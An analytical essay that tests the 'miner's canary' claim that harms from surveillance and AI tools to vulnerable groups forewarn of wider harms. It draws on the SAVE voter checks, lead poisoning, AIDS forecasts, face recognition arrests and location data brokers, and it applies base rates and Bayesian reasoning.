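# Do AI harms to vulnerable groups give early warning of wider harms?

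## The claim that harm to vulnerable groups warns everyone else

People who write about surveillance, policing and artificial intelligence often argue that a new technology first harms people with little power, and that those harms show what everyone else will face later. The history of one US government database makes this easy to believe. The federal government launched the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) in 1987 so that benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status, according to *What Is the SAVE System?* by Campaign Legal Center, a campaign group that has gone to court over SAVE. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked the system to Social Security records, which include most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their whole voter rolls. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026)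 reports that, by the government's count, SAVE has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens. A federal judge blocked the expanded version in June 2026 for breaking federal privacy law, but in September the Supreme Court let it run again for the time being.

So SAVE was used first on immigrants claiming benefits, and 38 years later on tens of millions of voters. It is harder to say whether the harm spread too. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with the newsroom ProPublica, found that SAVE's mistakes fell mainly on citizens born abroad. People often get a Social Security number years before they naturalise, and their Social Security record, which SAVE checks first, is not always updated. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, more than half of whom turned out to be citizens. The county clerk's staff had registered one of them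 at his naturalisation ceremony. Missouri had told counties to stop flagged voters from voting before anyone checked the results.

The wrongful flags mostly harmed people who had once been immigrants, and a voter born in Missouri was much less likely to be flagged. But that voter's confidential records were pooled with everybody else's. The judge objected to this pooling, and the loss of privacy affected almost everyone on the rolls.

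### From the miner's canary to the benefit card

The usual image for this argument is the miner's canary, the caged bird that miners carried underground because foul air would overcome it before it hurt them. Felix Cohen, the Interior Department lawyer who compiled the standard handbook of federal Indian law, applied the image to American Indians twice. In 1949 he wrote that the Indian tribe is the canary, and that when it droops "the poison gases of intolerance threaten all other minorities in our land". In *The Erosion of Indian Rights, 1950-1953* (1953), he wrote that the Indian shows when a country's politics turns from "fresh air to poison gas", and that the treatment of Indians reflects the state of American democratic faith.

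People constantly confuse the 1949 and 1953 sentences. Indian Country Today printed the 1949 words under the 1953 title in *Felix Cohen's Handbook of Federal Indian Law essential for all libraries*, then ran a correction noting nearly 50,000 references to the quotation online, most of them inaccurate. The difference matters because only the 1949 sentence contains a forecast, and that forecast is about other minorities, not the majority. The 1953 sentence treats Indian policy as a gauge.

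Neither passage is about technology. Cohen was fighting a particular policy, the federal retreat from tribal self-government. Cohen (1949) defined self-government as government by "the people who are most directly affected by the decisions". By 1953 the commissioner of the Bureau of Indian Affairs was Dillon Myer, who had run the wartime internment camps for Japanese Americans and who brought in former camp officials to supervise tribes. Termination, the policy of ending federal recognition of tribes, was about to follow. Cohen was Jewish, wrote within a few years of the Holocaust, and compared the Indian's place in America with the Jew's place in Germany. He had the same comparison in mind in *Alaska's Nuremberg Laws*, which attacked an act of Congress that let a government bureau take Alaskans' property because of their race.

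Strickland (1991), in *Indian Law and the Miner's Canary*, adopted the 1953 wording and called the treatment of Indians a barometer for society. His longest example is a dispute in Wisconsin, where crowds threw rocks and insults at Chippewa who were spearing fish under a treaty right. Another is *Employment Division v. Smith*, the 1990 case in which the Supreme Court let Oregon refuse unemployment benefits to two men fired for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony. The American Jewish Congress and some eighty other organisations warned of far-reaching consequences for religious freedom.

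The fishing dispute is evidence of hostility to the Chippewa, but not of any particular threat to anyone else. *Smith* happened to arise from a Native American ceremony, but its rule bound every believer in the country from the day the Court announced it.

In *The Miner's Canary* (2002), law professors Lani Guinier and Gerald Torres extended the image from Indian policy to race in general. They argued that the distress of racially marginalised people is the first sign of a danger to everybody, and that the fault lies in shared conditions rather than in the people harmed. They compared locating the problem in the victims to fitting the canary with a tiny gas mask while leaving the air as it was. They called the canary "diagnostic", and a diagnosis concerns a condition that already exists, so the miners are already breathing the gas too. But readers could easily take the argument as a prediction.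 Sterk (2002), in a review, summed up the book as "What affects them first eventually affects us all."

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, made technology central to this claim in an essay in The American Prospect (2014). Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had shocked the public but not her. A decade earlier, a young mother on welfare, whom Eubanks calls Dorothy, had told her that caseworkers looked through the purchase records of benefit cards. Dorothy said that poor women were the test subjects and told Eubanks, "You're next."

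From this, Eubanks argued more generally that designers try out the most sweeping surveillance tools in "low rights environments", such as poor communities, dictatorships and military operations, where nobody expects much accountability, and that these tools will "eventually be used on everyone". One of her examples is a sound cannon that a military contractor developed after the 2000 attack on the warship USS Cole, and that was used to disperse protesters in Pittsburgh in 2009. An older thesis, the imperial boomerang, is similarly that methods of control used in colonies and foreign wars will later be used at home.

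The sound cannon is better evidence than Dorothy's benefit card, which nobody extended to the middle class. Dorothy was right that others would be watched, but the surveillance Snowden exposed did not develop from the card. It used different tools, run by a different agency for a different purpose, and the NSA had begun collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, before Dorothy and Eubanks spoke.

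### Three claims that share the image

The canary stands for three different claims in these writings, and they need different evidence.

*Spread* is the claim that somebody will later use the same tool on other people. This is Eubanks's version, and SAVE is an example of it. Those other people have not yet been exposed to the tool, and whether they ever will be depends on decisions that officials, vendors and courts have yet to make.

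*Shared defect* is the claim, made by Guinier and Torres, that everyone already faces the same fault and one group feels it first. The harm can therefore become general without anyone extending anything to new people.

In the *barometer* version of the claim, a society's treatment of one group is a measure of the society's political health. This is Cohen's version, at least in the 1953 wording.

The claim that tools spread from vulnerable groups to everyone else is fairly simple to test, because researchers can find out when a tool reached prisoners or benefit claimants and when, if ever, it reached other people. The prediction needs a deadline, since a claim that a tool will "eventually" spread can never be proved wrong. The claim that a tool has the same defect for everyone can be tested without waiting. If a matching system makes mistakes about naturalised citizens, researchers can run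 the same check on a sample of native-born voters and count the errors.

The barometer claim is much harder to test. A test would need a measure of political health that does not already include the treatment of the group in question, and Cohen offered none. Congress adopted termination as its policy in August 1953, which by Cohen's barometer meant that political health was declining. Nine months later, the Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which greatly improved the legal position of Black Americans. A defender of the barometer could point instead to Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists in the same years. The events fit either reading, so they can't show whether the barometer works. Of the three claims, only spread and shared defect make predictions that a record of cases could contradict.

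### The argument in four premises

In its spread version, which is the most common one in writing about technology, the argument needs four premises:

1. Harmful tools reach vulnerable groups before they reach the general population, meaning people whom nobody singles out by a status such as prisoner, migrant, benefit claimant or colonial subject.
2. Such tools then spread beyond the group that met them first.
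3. The harm spreads with the tool.
4. The warning comes early enough for someone to act, and someone heeds it.

The argument works only if all four premises hold, so the forecast can be shaky even when each premise is likely. If, hypothetically, each premise had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Shared defect has fewer requirements. The fault must be common to everyone and show early in one group, and someone must notice it.

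Many people who accept that surveillance tools spread would still question whether the harm spreads too. Even Eubanks (2018), in *The Digital Poorhouse*, wrote that everyone now lives under data analytics but that people of colour, migrants and the poor bear a much heavier burden of monitoring and sorting. The Century Foundation similarly describes mass surveillance as affecting everyone, and the already disadvantaged most of all. If that is right, better-off readers told "You're next" may encounter the same tools but, for a long time, little of the harm that Dorothy described.

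A warning also may not change what officials do. In 2019 Texas used state data to look for noncitizens on its voter rolls, but gave up once it became clear that the method had misidentified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised. Six years later, Texas was nevertheless among the first states to try the expanded SAVE, which made the same kind of error about the same kind of people. It ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through the system.

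Each case raises four questions: who met the tool or harm first, who met it next, whether the harm took the same form, and what stopped or slowed it. The last question tends to get the least attention. Inconvenience was a good part of what slowed the use of SAVE on voters. The Texas Tribune explains that before 2025, election officials had to search for one voter at a time, pay for each search, and supply an immigration number that nobody collects when registering voters. Fewer than a dozen states had signed up to use it for voter checks. Then an executive order made access free and the department built the bulk search, which removed the inconvenience.

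### What "vulnerable group" and "AI incident" mean

A group is vulnerable if its members are more exposed to a harm than most of the population, more easily hurt by it, or less able to refuse or contest it. These are separate properties, though writers often conflate them because the same people frequently have all three.

Exposure is how often someone encounters the tool. Eubanks points out that people face extra data collection when they claim benefits, walk through a heavily policed neighbourhood or cross a border. Sensitivity is how much damage the same exposure does. The canary illustrates sensitivity alone. It breathes the same air as the miners, and Indian Country Today attributes its early death to its small size and fast metabolism. The Texas voter check is a close parallel. Every registered voter went through the same search, but naturalised citizens fared worse because their Social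 Security records were more likely to be out of date.

Applicants for public assistance also lack recourse. Eubanks's *American Prospect* essay describes a form that lets the office share their criminal, financial, medical and family information with other agencies and private companies. They can legally refuse to sign it, but then they can't get food stamps or emergency housing help, or even talk to a caseworker.

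A group can lack recourse without being heavily watched. The law-review article *The Surveillance Gap* describes low-wage workers, many of them undocumented immigrants, who leave almost no paper trail, not even a pay stub connecting them to an employer. This lack of records is part of why they risk wage theft and dangerous conditions and are out of reach of the government offices and charities that might help.

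Whether harm to one group predicts harm to others depends on why that group suffered first. If it was more sensitive, its injuries are reasonable evidence of a fault that also affects others. If it was more exposed, its injuries predict wider harm only if other people's exposure later rises. If the harm depended on the victims' being unable to fight back, it may never spread, because people with lawyers, votes and friendly officials will stop it. Some 70 Missouri county clerks, Republicans and Democrats, wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the voter rolls, and benefit claimants rarely have that kind of official support.

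AI harms are recorded as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A system that works as its designers intended still causes an incident if its use violates someone's rights, and much of the harm from surveillance is of this kind.

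The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for potential rather than actual harm. In these terms, the claim is that an incident affecting a vulnerable group is evidence of a hazard for everyone else. SAVE may fall outside the definition because, as reporters describe it, the system matches records across government databases, which need not involve AI in any usual sense. An AI incident database might therefore never list the harm to a citizen who loses a vote because of SAVE.

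## What an early warning is and how to test for one

Harm to one group is an early warning for everyone else only if it gives reason to think a wider harm is more likely, early enough for someone to act. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a European report on disease monitoring, defines early warning as identifying a change in risk, and uses "early detection" for the first finding of a disease in a place that did not have it before. Similarly, a county clerk who discovers that SAVE flags naturalised citizens has detected a harm. Whether the discovery is also a warning to voters born in Missouri depends on how much it should raise their estimate of the danger to themselves.

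Four measures help test for an early warning. The *base rate* is the share of all harmful tools that spread to the general population, wherever they started. The *positive predictive value* is the share that spread among tools that started with a vulnerable group. *Sensitivity* is the share that started with a vulnerable group among tools that spread to the general population. *Lead time* is the time between the first visible harm in a vulnerable group and its appearance in the general population. All four work equally well for harms that don't involve a new tool.

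### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments and companies introduce 300 harmful tools. They start 200 of them on vulnerable groups and 100 elsewhere.

| Where the tool started | Spread | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vulnerable group | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All tools | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Of the 50 widespread tools, 40 began with vulnerable groups, a sensitivity of 80%. But a benefit claimant who has just met a new tool, and is deciding whether to warn the neighbours, needs to know how often tools that begin with vulnerable groups go on to spread. Of the 200 that began this way, 40 spread. The positive predictive value is therefore 20%, and the warning would be wrong four times out of five.

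The starting point is somewhat informative, since only 10% of the tools that started elsewhere spread. Overall, 50 of the 300 tools spread, or about 17%, so learning that a tool began with a vulnerable group should raise the estimated chance that it spreads from 17% to 20%. The 80% figure suggested a much stronger link because two-thirds of all the tools began with vulnerable groups. If all 300 had begun there, sensitivity would be 100%, but the starting point would be useless for predicting which tools spread.

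Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the figures:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate ÷ share of all tools that start with vulnerable groups

In this example, the positive predictive value is 0.80 × 0.167 ÷ 0.667, or 0.20. Histories that start from widespread tools can supply only one of these three terms, the sensitivity. They therefore can't establish how well harm to vulnerable groups predicts harm to everyone, because that is the positive predictive value and calculating it requires all three.

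A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings recommend measuring the trade-off between missed events and false alarms for each warning sign. A regulator who investigated every tool that started with a vulnerable group would catch 40 of the 50 that spread, miss 10, and open 160 investigations into tools that would not spread. If investigations cost little and the general harm would be grave, that could be worthwhile. Those 160 are false alarms only as forecasts of wider harm, since the tools still harmed the people who first encountered them.

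A warning can also come too early to be useful. Someone who warned voters about SAVE in 1987 would have been right, but 38 years early, and could hardly have told them what to do about it or when.

### The tools that never spread

Most evidence for the spread claim is retrospective, so it is more likely to include technologies that did spread. Eubanks could write about the spread of the sound cannon because it had reached Pittsburgh. A scoring system that one welfare office tried for a year and dropped is unlikely to be written about.

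This distorts even an honest count. Suppose that records survive for every tool in the invented example that spread, but for only one in ten of those that did not. A researcher would then find 40 tools that started with vulnerable groups and spread, and 16 that started with them and did not, giving an apparent positive predictive value of 71%. Among tools that started elsewhere, the researcher would find 10 that spread and 9 that did not, or 53%. Most tools would seem to spread, wherever they started. The missing records would also hide part of the real difference, because tools that started with vulnerable groups are twice as likely to spread as the others but would look only about a third more likely.

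Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated a related mistake in their own field in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They took the name "prosecutor's fallacy" from a Californian criminal case in which a mathematics instructor put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The court reversed the conviction. Several people in a city of millions might fit the description, so someone who matched it could still quite possibly be innocent, even though any one innocent person was very unlikely to match.

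Ecologists look for signs that an animal population is close to collapse, such as rising variance or successive readings that become more alike. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations whose living conditions never got worse, and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed the warning signs just before they collapsed, more strongly than populations that had not collapsed, even though nothing had been driving them towards collapse. Anyone who tested the signs only on known collapses would have wrongly counted these cases as successes. Boettiger and Hastings therefore recommend studying a complete set of cases, including those where nothing happened.

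Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honeybee colonies that survived as well as colonies that collapsed. In theory, colonies should show signs of critical slowing down before they collapse, and the team did find such trends in temperature records from real hives. But the trends did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, but still not well. The team's simulations also indicated that reliable detection would take longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have.

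A comparable test for surveillance tools would list every tool that a set of prisons or welfare offices introduced in some past decade, whatever became of it, and then follow each one over time. Cohen, Guinier and Torres, and Eubanks did not try to do this. Incident databases can't fill the gap on their own, because they depend on what people choose to report.

### Children and lead

Public health has long used vulnerable groups as warnings. A sentinel population is a group that doctors watch because they expect disease or poisoning to show in it first. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* explains that a sentinel can be useful because it is more exposed or more susceptible than the people of interest. Young children are both more exposed and more susceptible to lead than adults. They swallow more of it because they put dusty hands in their mouths, they absorb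 a larger share of what they swallow, and it does more damage to a developing brain, according to Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

In the 1960s, American hospitals admitted thousands of children every year with brain disease caused by lead, and about one in four died (Lanphear, 2007, *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning*). Doctors mostly blamed old paint in decaying houses, which made it look like a problem of poor children in bad housing. But American cars were emitting some 200,000 tons of lead a year, and researchers were finding raised lead levels in the general population, especially in children who lived near busy roads but not necessarily in run-down housing. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) calls this a second epidemic. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted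 the first federal rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, remember considerable concern that attention to petrol would draw resources away from paint.

National surveys later showed how widespread lead exposure had been. In 1976–1980, 88.2% of children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that can affect cognitive development. By 1988–1991 the figure was 8.9%, according to *Blood Lead Levels*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average for the whole population fell by 78%, from about 13 micrograms to 2.8, and the fall was proportionally similar in every age group. Refiners had cut the lead in petrol by 99.8% between 1976 and 1990, and food companies had nearly stopped using lead solder in cans. Because adults' levels fell in step with children's, adults must also have been taking in much lead from these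 sources.

Lead harmed adults too. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* reviews long-term studies of the general population that linked higher blood lead to more deaths, mainly from heart and circulatory disease, even at levels below 10 micrograms. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least half of the world's population in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead above the level that would prompt action today.

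The inference from harm in children to harm in everyone held, but children were not the first to show the danger of leaded petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes a cluster of poisonings in the 1920s among refinery workers in Bayway, New Jersey. Four in five of the affected workers had convulsions, and five died. This was about fifty years before the federal rule, yet after a short pause producers went back to adding lead to petrol.

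Many of the most severely poisoned children had eaten paint chips, which few adults do, so their deaths alone could not show that petrol was contaminating everyone else. Researchers had to measure lead in blood, dust and dirt to establish that. Lead also harmed adults differently, and exposure remained unequal. In 1988–1991, an estimated 35% of poor Black children in central cities still had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 5% of better-off white children outside them.

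### The heterosexual epidemic that the West expected

In 1983 Jan Gerstoft, a Danish doctor, made the same kind of inference about AIDS. Gay men, people who injected drugs and people with haemophilia were falling ill. He wrote that the disease had so far hit only "specific and vulnerable patient groups", but that there was no reason to believe it would stay in them, and he expected it to spread.

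By 1987 this had become a public alarm across much of the West. Oprah Winfrey told American viewers that research studies projected that one in five heterosexuals could be dead of AIDS within three years. *What Ever Happened to AIDS and Straight Men?* (Gray, 2004) reports that some 900,000 Americans had received an AIDS diagnosis since 1981, and that heterosexual men and women made up about 90% of the population but 15% of the adult cases. In Denmark about 2,000 people died, overwhelmingly members of the groups that everyone had associated with the disease. *Preventing the heterosexual epidemic* (Wung-Sung, 2026) concludes that the high rate of infection among gay men there did not spread to the heterosexual population.

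Careful forecasters did much better. In Britain, newspapers were still quoting a 1985 prediction of a million AIDS victims by 1991, but a government working group under the statistician Sir David Cox had three years of HIV test results and expected far fewer. It forecast 10,000 to 30,000 cases in England and Wales from 1987 to 1992 and advised planning for 13,000, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. It estimated that 2,000 to 5,500 people had caught the virus through heterosexual sex. Connor (1993), in *Myth 3*, judged that the lower figure was probably nearer the truth, and that official forecasts from 1988 onwards had been accurate. Even so, the Cox group warned of "the potential for spread within the general population".

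An infection keeps spreading in a population only if each infected person passes it to more than one other on average. *Estimating historic and recent non-sexual HIV transmission to women in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a Swiss study that put the figure for heterosexual sex at 0.44 over a lifetime. At that rate, 100 infected heterosexuals would infect 44 others, who would infect about 19 more, and the chain would die out after about 79 new infections in total. New cases kept arriving from outside, through shared needles for example, but they could not start a self-sustaining epidemic. The sociologist Edward Laumann also said, according to the Minnesota Daily, that most heterosexuals had little sexual contact with the groups where infection was common.

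These conditions were specific to certain places. In Malawi, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, more than 10% of adults came to have HIV, and Gerstoft's reasoning would have worked well in Lusaka, Zambia's capital. *The differential impacts of non-locally acquired infections and treatment interventions* reports that heterosexual sex was the route of transmission for 68% of new HIV diagnoses in Eastern Europe in 2017.

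Prevention explains only part of the gap between the Western forecasts and what happened. It did matter, and a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards. The Cox group thought that gay men's changed behaviour was probably why new cases were growing more slowly, and Copenhagen handed out more than a million free syringes. But less than two months before the CDC launched its campaign, its head of epidemiology, Harold Jaffe, publicly called the risk to straight Americans "very small", and the agency already had research indicating that the virus passed poorly through vaginal sex.

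One warning from a vulnerable group did prove correct. People with haemophilia depended on clotting medicine made from donated blood, and Danish doctors knew by 1983 that American haemophiliacs were getting AIDS. By 1985, 85 of the roughly 300 haemophiliacs in Denmark had tested positive. Wung-Sung writes that politicians paid real attention only after news broke that a traffic accident victim had received infected blood. Anyone might need a transfusion, so the haemophiliacs' infections were a sign of danger to the whole country, much as lead in children's blood had been in America.

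In each of these cases the illness appeared early in a vulnerable group, but whether a forecast was good depended on the route by which harm could reach other people, such as car exhaust, the blood supply or sex. *Artificial Canaries*, a paper on AI governance, is named after the miners' bird, but it also chooses its warning signs by looking at how one thing leads to another. It asks experts to map which developments in AI would lead to which others, rather than starting from who is getting hurt.

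### Children as canaries for AI

Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation applies the sentinel idea to AI in a working paper, *Children as Canaries* (2025). He argues that harms to children from algorithms "reliably precede" the recognition of the same harms in adults. He drew about 7,300 terms for harm from 40 documents, including UNICEF assessments and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and cross-checked them against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

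The documents can't show who was harmed first, because they are about children and Gilly describes no matching set about adults. Many terms for harm in such documents show what child-protection bodies worry about. The convention dates from 1989, so it is little help in working out when an injury from face recognition happened.

Gilly offers three mechanisms. Children must attend school, so they can't refuse the systems that schools install. Their judgement is still developing, which makes them easier to manipulate. Educational and social platforms also collect a great deal of their data, although the law gives it special protection. These are good reasons to expect children to suffer early and badly, but weaker reasons to expect adults to suffer next. Gilly suggests that an adult may dismiss a chatbot's unreliable answer where a child would accept it, and that an adult can leave an employer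 who uses intrusive software. If immaturity and compulsory attendance cause the harm, it may stay with children for the same sort of reason that HIV mostly stayed within certain groups in Denmark.

He admits a large exception for harms at work, which adults meet first because children don't apply for jobs. His examples include automated hiring systems and illustrators whose pictures AI companies used as training data. He therefore limits the theory to surveillance, prediction and attention-seeking platforms in places that children can't leave. That is a reasonable description of where children are exposed, but an estimate of how often AI harms start with children also has to count cases like the illustrators', where adults were harmed first.

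Within those limits, Gilly presents three domains, only one of which has a measured lead time. His example of predictive scoring is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in 2016 to predict child maltreatment. ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, which scores adult defendants, that same year, so algorithms were already scoring adults. On recommender systems, he cites Facebook's internal research, including a finding that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. But he calls political polarisation and radicalisation among adults "contemporaneous". He says clinical proof of harm to teenagers came first, and the timing of that proof depends on whom researchers chose to study.

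The measured lead time comes from face recognition. Gilly writes that the school district in Lockport, New York, activated its system in May 2019, so children were "already being scanned" about eight months before Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. He calls the arrest the first high-profile case of its kind.

The May date is wrong. On 30 May 2019, Klein (2019) reported in *District's Plan to Use Facial Recognition Tech for Safety* that the state education department had halted a trial the Lockport school district had planned for the following week. The district still began what it called initial implementation on 3 June, and the state ordered it to stop (WKBW, *NYS Education Department directs Lockport School District to stop testing*). The department approved the system that November (ACLU, *New York Creates First-in-the-Nation Moratorium on Facial Recognition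 in Schools*). The superintendent said the system became operational on 2 January 2020 (Security Magazine, *NY School District Begins Facial Recognition Use*, 2020). If we use that date, children's routine exposure began in the same month as Williams's arrest. Counting from the June test instead gives a lead of about seven months.

But police had arrested another adult on a false face match before Williams. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks on 5 February 2019 after face recognition software wrongly linked him to a hotel theft, and he spent ten days in jail, NBC Bay Area reports from his lawsuit. That was four months before Lockport's first test and almost eleven months before the system went into regular use, so police were already acting on face matches before the school had scanned anyone. The AI Incident Database, which Gilly consulted, holds a news report of the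 case, *He spent 10 days in jail* (2020).

The order was easy to reverse because a case's profile depends on when journalists hear of it. ABC30 describes Parks as the third person known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way, although police arrested him almost a year before Williams. Gilly's phrase "high-profile" is still accurate.

The comparison also involves two different kinds of harm. In *A NY School Is Using Face Surveillance On Its Students*, McCormack and Coyle objected that Lockport would scan the faces of children as young as five, a loss of privacy. Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) explains that the state had made it a condition that no students go into the database of potential threats. Parks, by contrast, lost his liberty. The objections in Lockport led to a state moratorium on face recognition in schools in 2020 and a ban in 2023, which protect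 pupils but do nothing for a man in Parks's position.

Parks's case is evidence against the theory about children, but not against the broader claim about vulnerable groups. He is a Black man who had served six years in prison, and he considered a plea deal for a crime he did not commit. According to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU of New Jersey, police had fingerprints and DNA from the real suspect but ignored them in favour of the face match. The case does not show whether similar mistakes later reached people with more power to fight back.

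### Four questions for every case

These examples suggest what a useful answer to each of the four questions has to include.

1. *Who met the tool or harm first?* The answer needs the date on which somebody used the tool or suffered the harm. The date of the first news story can put Williams ahead of Parks.

2. *Who met it next?* This takes a named group, a date and a link between the two uses, such as a shared database, vendor, law or design. Without a link, two agencies may simply have had similar ideas. For a shared defect, the link is a common exposure, like lead in the air.

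3. *Did the harm come along in the same form?* Lead damaged children's brains and adults' hearts, so a change of form does not rule out a real warning. But a tool can also spread and leave most of its harm behind.

4. *What stopped or slowed it?* Sometimes an official or a court steps in, as the education department did in Lockport. Sometimes the conditions for spread are missing, as they were for HIV among most heterosexuals in Denmark. This question applies just as much to tools that never left the group they started with. They are the 160 in the worked example, and a positive predictive value calculated without them will come out too high.

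## Why harmful tools reach vulnerable groups first, and what makes them spread

Records of the tools that never spread are scarce, but theory could partly fill the gap. If we knew why tools start where they do and what makes them spread, we could identify the ones to worry about in advance. But there is little theory either. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, observed that why surveillance technologies keep spreading to new uses had received little theoretical or empirical attention. Much of what exists comes from people working on other subjects, such as welfare, war or gun control.

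### Where people can't refuse

Eubanks uses the idea of "low-rights environments", which appears in her 2014 essay and her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), to explain why harmful tools are used on vulnerable groups first. Judging by her cases, these environments arise where people must deal with the state, have little recourse and face public suspicion.

People have to deal with an agency when only it can give them something they need. Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that designers test tools where people already expect to trade one human right, such as privacy, for another, such as food or housing. In Los Angeles, homeless people who wanted housing answered a survey that asked whether they were having unprotected sex, ran drugs for money or had a warrant out for them. The answers went to 168 agencies, and the police could get some of the information just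 by asking. The area had about 58,000 homeless people and very little housing to offer, so most respondents could expect nothing in return.

People in Indiana had little recourse when the state's automated welfare system went wrong. In 2006 the state signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars with IBM and other companies to replace local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. The new system turned down a million applications in three years, according to Princeton CITP's account of the launch of the book *Automating Inequality*. Most people lost their benefits for "failure to cooperate", which could mean one missing signature on a hundred-page form. Omega Young lost her food stamps and medical cover even though she had told the help centre she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her case the day after she died.

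Public suspicion of poor people makes these tools politically easier to introduce. Michigan Radio (2014), reporting on Eubanks's research, pointed to the continuing argument over whether people on food benefits should be "allowed" to buy soft drinks. People who already think they should have a say in what poor people buy are unlikely to object to a card that records those purchases.

In Eubanks's own history, though, a welfare rights movement in the 1960s and 1970s won poor Americans constitutional protections that officials had often ignored. Facing a recession and no longer legally able to turn people away by discriminating, officials commissioned computer systems. The share of Americans below the poverty line who received the main cash benefit for families fell from nearly half in 1973 to 30% a decade later. The recession and the political backlash may explain much of that fall. But if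 Eubanks is right about the sequence, officials brought in the computers because claimants' rights had grown, and used them to get around those rights.

Welfare tools also start with the poor because benefits offices buy software for paying benefits, so claimants are the first to encounter it, whatever anyone thinks of their rights. Some critics see a deliberate choice. *Pilots, Pushbacks, and the Panopticon*, from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, argues that governments try out border technology on refugees and migrants because these groups have little chance to challenge it. It compares this with pilot schemes on Aboriginal people in Australia and benefit claimants in Britain. That may well be true, but border technology has to start at a border, so its starting point is weak evidence of a motive. A tool that could have been introduced anywhere would be a better test.

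### Tools that began with the general public

Face recognition is such a tool. Clearview AI, a New York company, built its system by copying photographs from Facebook and other websites without asking the people in them, and by early 2020 it had about three billion. A person could end up in the database just because friends had posted pictures of them. Some of the first users were investors and wealthy acquaintances of the company, one of whom saw his daughter having dinner with a man and used the app to identify him. Police then became Clearview's main customers, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also signed up.

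So Clearview first affected more or less everyone with a public photograph, but it now most affects people whom the police or immigration officers are looking for, or wrongly think they have found. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid, a Black man, for thefts in Louisiana after Louisiana officers relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent most of a week in jail.

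Location data followed a similar path. Ordinary phone apps pass their users' whereabouts to advertising brokers, and government agencies found they could buy the data too. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. Agencies took the position that they could still buy data available to any advertiser. Immigration agencies used the data to look for people crossing the border, and a broker that supplied US military contractors collected data from a Muslim prayer app. App users in general were affected first, but migrants are probably affected most now, because a location trail can lead to their deportation.

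ICE also collects such data by requiring migrants to use SmartLINK, an app that checks their faces, voices and locations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reclaiming Privacy Rights* reports that the agency has monitored more than 700,000 people through the app since April 2024. Other phone owners, in contrast, gave brokers their locations when they tapped "allow" on a weather app.

The first users of home doorbell cameras were paying customers, and they suffered some of the early harm. In 2023 Ring, the Amazon company that sells the best-known model, agreed to pay $5.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. For several years, until 2024, the police could also ask householders for footage through Ring's app. Householders can unplug a camera they dislike, but delivery drivers have no control over the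 cameras they pass at door after door. The cameras are now probably a greater threat to delivery workers, and to passers-by whom nervous neighbours report as suspicious, than to the people who own them.

Consumer DNA tests are different because they exposed people whom police databases had mostly missed. In April 2018, Californian police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former policeman, as the Golden State Killer. Investigators had uploaded crime-scene DNA to GEDmatch, a free website where hobby genealogists compared their test results, and had worked through the family trees of distant relatives. White Americans were the easiest to trace this way because most people who bought the tests were of European descent. Police DNA databases come from arrests and convictions and hold a disproportionate number of Black Americans. White Americans are still the most exposed to genealogy searches, including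 those who never took a test but have a cousin who did. Users objected, and in 2019 GEDmatch closed its profiles to the police unless their owners opted in.

In three of these four cases, the tool reached the public first and its worst effects later fell on people with less power, the reverse of the spread claim. These cases were chosen because they are exceptions, so they can't show how common exceptions are. But they do show that a company can launch an intrusive tool outside a low-rights environment. Customers accept terms they have not read and have little recourse afterwards. Eubanks herself notes that, apart from credit reports, Americans have remarkably little access to the equations that shape their chances in life. She suggests that designers ask whether people who are not poor would tolerate a tool. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed *Automating Inequality* for Jotwell,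 calls that test too optimistic for private companies because people barely resist corporate targeting.

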